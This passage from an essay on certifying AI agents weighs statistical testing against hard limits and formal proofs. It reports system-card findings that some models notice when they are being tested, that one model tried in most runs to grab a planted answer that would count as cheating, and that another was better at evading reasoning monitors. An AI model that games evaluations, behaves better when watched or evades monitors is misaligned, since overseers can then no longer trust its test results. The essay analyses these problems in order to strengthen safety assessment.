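People easily overestimate how much test results show. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) says that if a driverless car covers a million miles without a test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a car with exactly that failure rate would complete the million miles about 37 per cent of the time, so the test is only weak evidence that the rate is lower. The paper adds that the inference also depends on conditions staying the same,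 and human drivers might become more aggressive around driverless cars once they are used to them.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Richard and colleagues doubt this for agents, because each step depends on the one before and early differences spread. Repeated scenarios are a more basic problem. Suppose the 3,000 trials consist of 100 scenarios, each run 30 times, and the agent nearly always does the same thing in a given scenario. The tester then has little more than 100 independent results, and can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 3 per cent, which would allow 30,000 failures a day. Testers therefore learn more from adding new scenarios than from repeating old ones.

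An agent's stored memories can change its behaviour even if nobody installs a new version, so its test results may go out of date while the paperwork still describes the same system.

The spark test has a similar statistical weakness, since 4,000 contacts without an ignition show only that the ignition rate is below about one in 1,300. Engineers compensate by testing with more energy than the circuit will have in use. Someone testing an agent's advice can write harder questions or hire people to attack the agent, but can't make every trial 50% more dangerous.

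### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave differently if its surroundings suggest a test, whereas methane ignites at the same energy whether or not anyone is testing. Developers' own reports from 2026 contain signs that models do notice tests. OpenAI calls a model's reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee it *metagaming*. Metagaming does no harm by itself, but a model would need it to get round a safeguard deliberately.

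OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model had to solve difficult hacking problems by finding a hidden piece of text. OpenAI placed a second copy in the software that ran the test, where taking it would be cheating. GPT-6 Astra never tried to take that copy, while another OpenAI model, Sol, tried to in most runs. However, in about half the runs Astra mentioned in its written reasoning how the test would be graded, so it may have left the copy alone either because it respected the restriction or because it suspected a trap. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

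The system card for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), reports more signs that the model detected it was being tested. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview covers the same problem. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the card, the model made roughly 30 per cent more remarks about being tested than Claude Opus 4.6 did. Anthropic attributed most of the increase to more frequent refusals and to how the model phrased them, rather than to a large change in how it reasoned about tests. Counting remarks is therefore a crude measure of that reasoning. OpenAI also warns that metagaming may not remain visible in a model's written reasoning, so a count could be too low.

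None of this proves that the models behave worse when they don't recognise a test, but it does weaken the statistics. Suppose a model recognises half of the 3,000 trials and behaves unusually well in those. Only the other 1,500 are evidence of its ordinary conduct, and the bound on the failure rate doubles to two in a thousand. If it recognises the most dangerous scenarios most easily, the trials provide the least evidence about the most serious failures. A limit outside the model avoids this problem because the gateway blocks a 51-dollar refund whether or not the model takes the situation for a test.

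### Proving limits on effects

Dalrymple and colleagues think that testing alone will not be enough for powerful AI systems. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. They propose that developers should instead provide a *guarantee*, ideally a mathematical proof, built from three parts:

- A *safety specification* states precisely which effects are acceptable.
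- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
- A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or at least calculates an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The world model is necessary because harm usually happens after an output has left the software. Without one, a verifier can prove only facts about inputs and outputs, for example, that the agent never issues a refund above 50 dollars. It can't prove that nobody gets hurt, because that also depends on what the outputs cause.

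The ignition curve used in intrinsic safety is a small world model, which shows whether a given voltage and capacitance can ignite the gas. Experimenters could measure it because the question was so narrow. A world model for the advice about the gas heater would have to cover the room, its ventilation, the customer's health and whether the customer follows the advice. Dalrymple and colleagues use harmful advice as an example of something very difficult to specify. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases.

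They suggest handling human behaviour by listing everything a person might do and proving that the system is safe in each case. The assessor similarly puts the worst possible load on a circuit. This method works if the worst case is tolerable. The worst thing the accounts department might do in response to an agent's email is not tolerable, so the verifier could not prove that the email was safe.

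Small errors in the world model can also add up. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan of n steps that is safe according to the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With an error rate of one in a thousand per step, a plan of 100 steps is safe with a probability of at least 90 per cent. For 1,000 steps, the guaranteed probability falls to 37 per cent, even though the proof is correct.

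Critics may say that the world is too complicated to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reasonably answer that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because the knowledge might exist only inside a neural network that nobody can read, and an assessor could hardly base an approval on a model that nobody could check.

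For now, proof is most useful where the world model is small. A proof about the refund agent needs only a description of how money moves between the gateway, the account and the customer. A verifier could check that no sequence of calls withdraws more than the limit, but this check would not show whether the right customers got the money.

### What a limit and a test can each certify

A limit can certify the worst case for a harm that somebody has listed and can measure. A test can estimate how often something goes wrong in conditions like those of the test. An assessor needs both to work out an expected loss. If an agent takes N actions, fails with a probability of at most p and can lose at most L each time, then the expected loss is at most

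N × p × L.

With 20 refunds a day, a failure rate below one in a thousand and a cap of 50 dollars per refund, the expected loss is below 20 × 0.001 × 50 = 1 dollar a day. The failure rate comes from 3,000 varied trials. If those trials were misleading, perhaps because the model recognised the test, the expected loss is higher, but the cap still limits each refund to 50 dollars.

| Harm | What a limit can certify | What a test can estimate |
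|---|---|---|
| A refund to the wrong customer | At most $50 each time | How often it happens |
| Code that passes its tests but is faulty | Which systems the code can reach | How often the agent writes such code |
| Persuasion | How many words the agent can send, and how fast | The average change in opinion in a particular setting |
| Dangerous advice | Nothing, if the agent can write freely | How often it happens on the questions asked |

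In the last row, the assessor has no value for L. If an agent answers 200 questions a day, a record of 3,000 clean trials does not rule out one dangerous answer every five days, and any of those dangerous answers could be the one about the heater.
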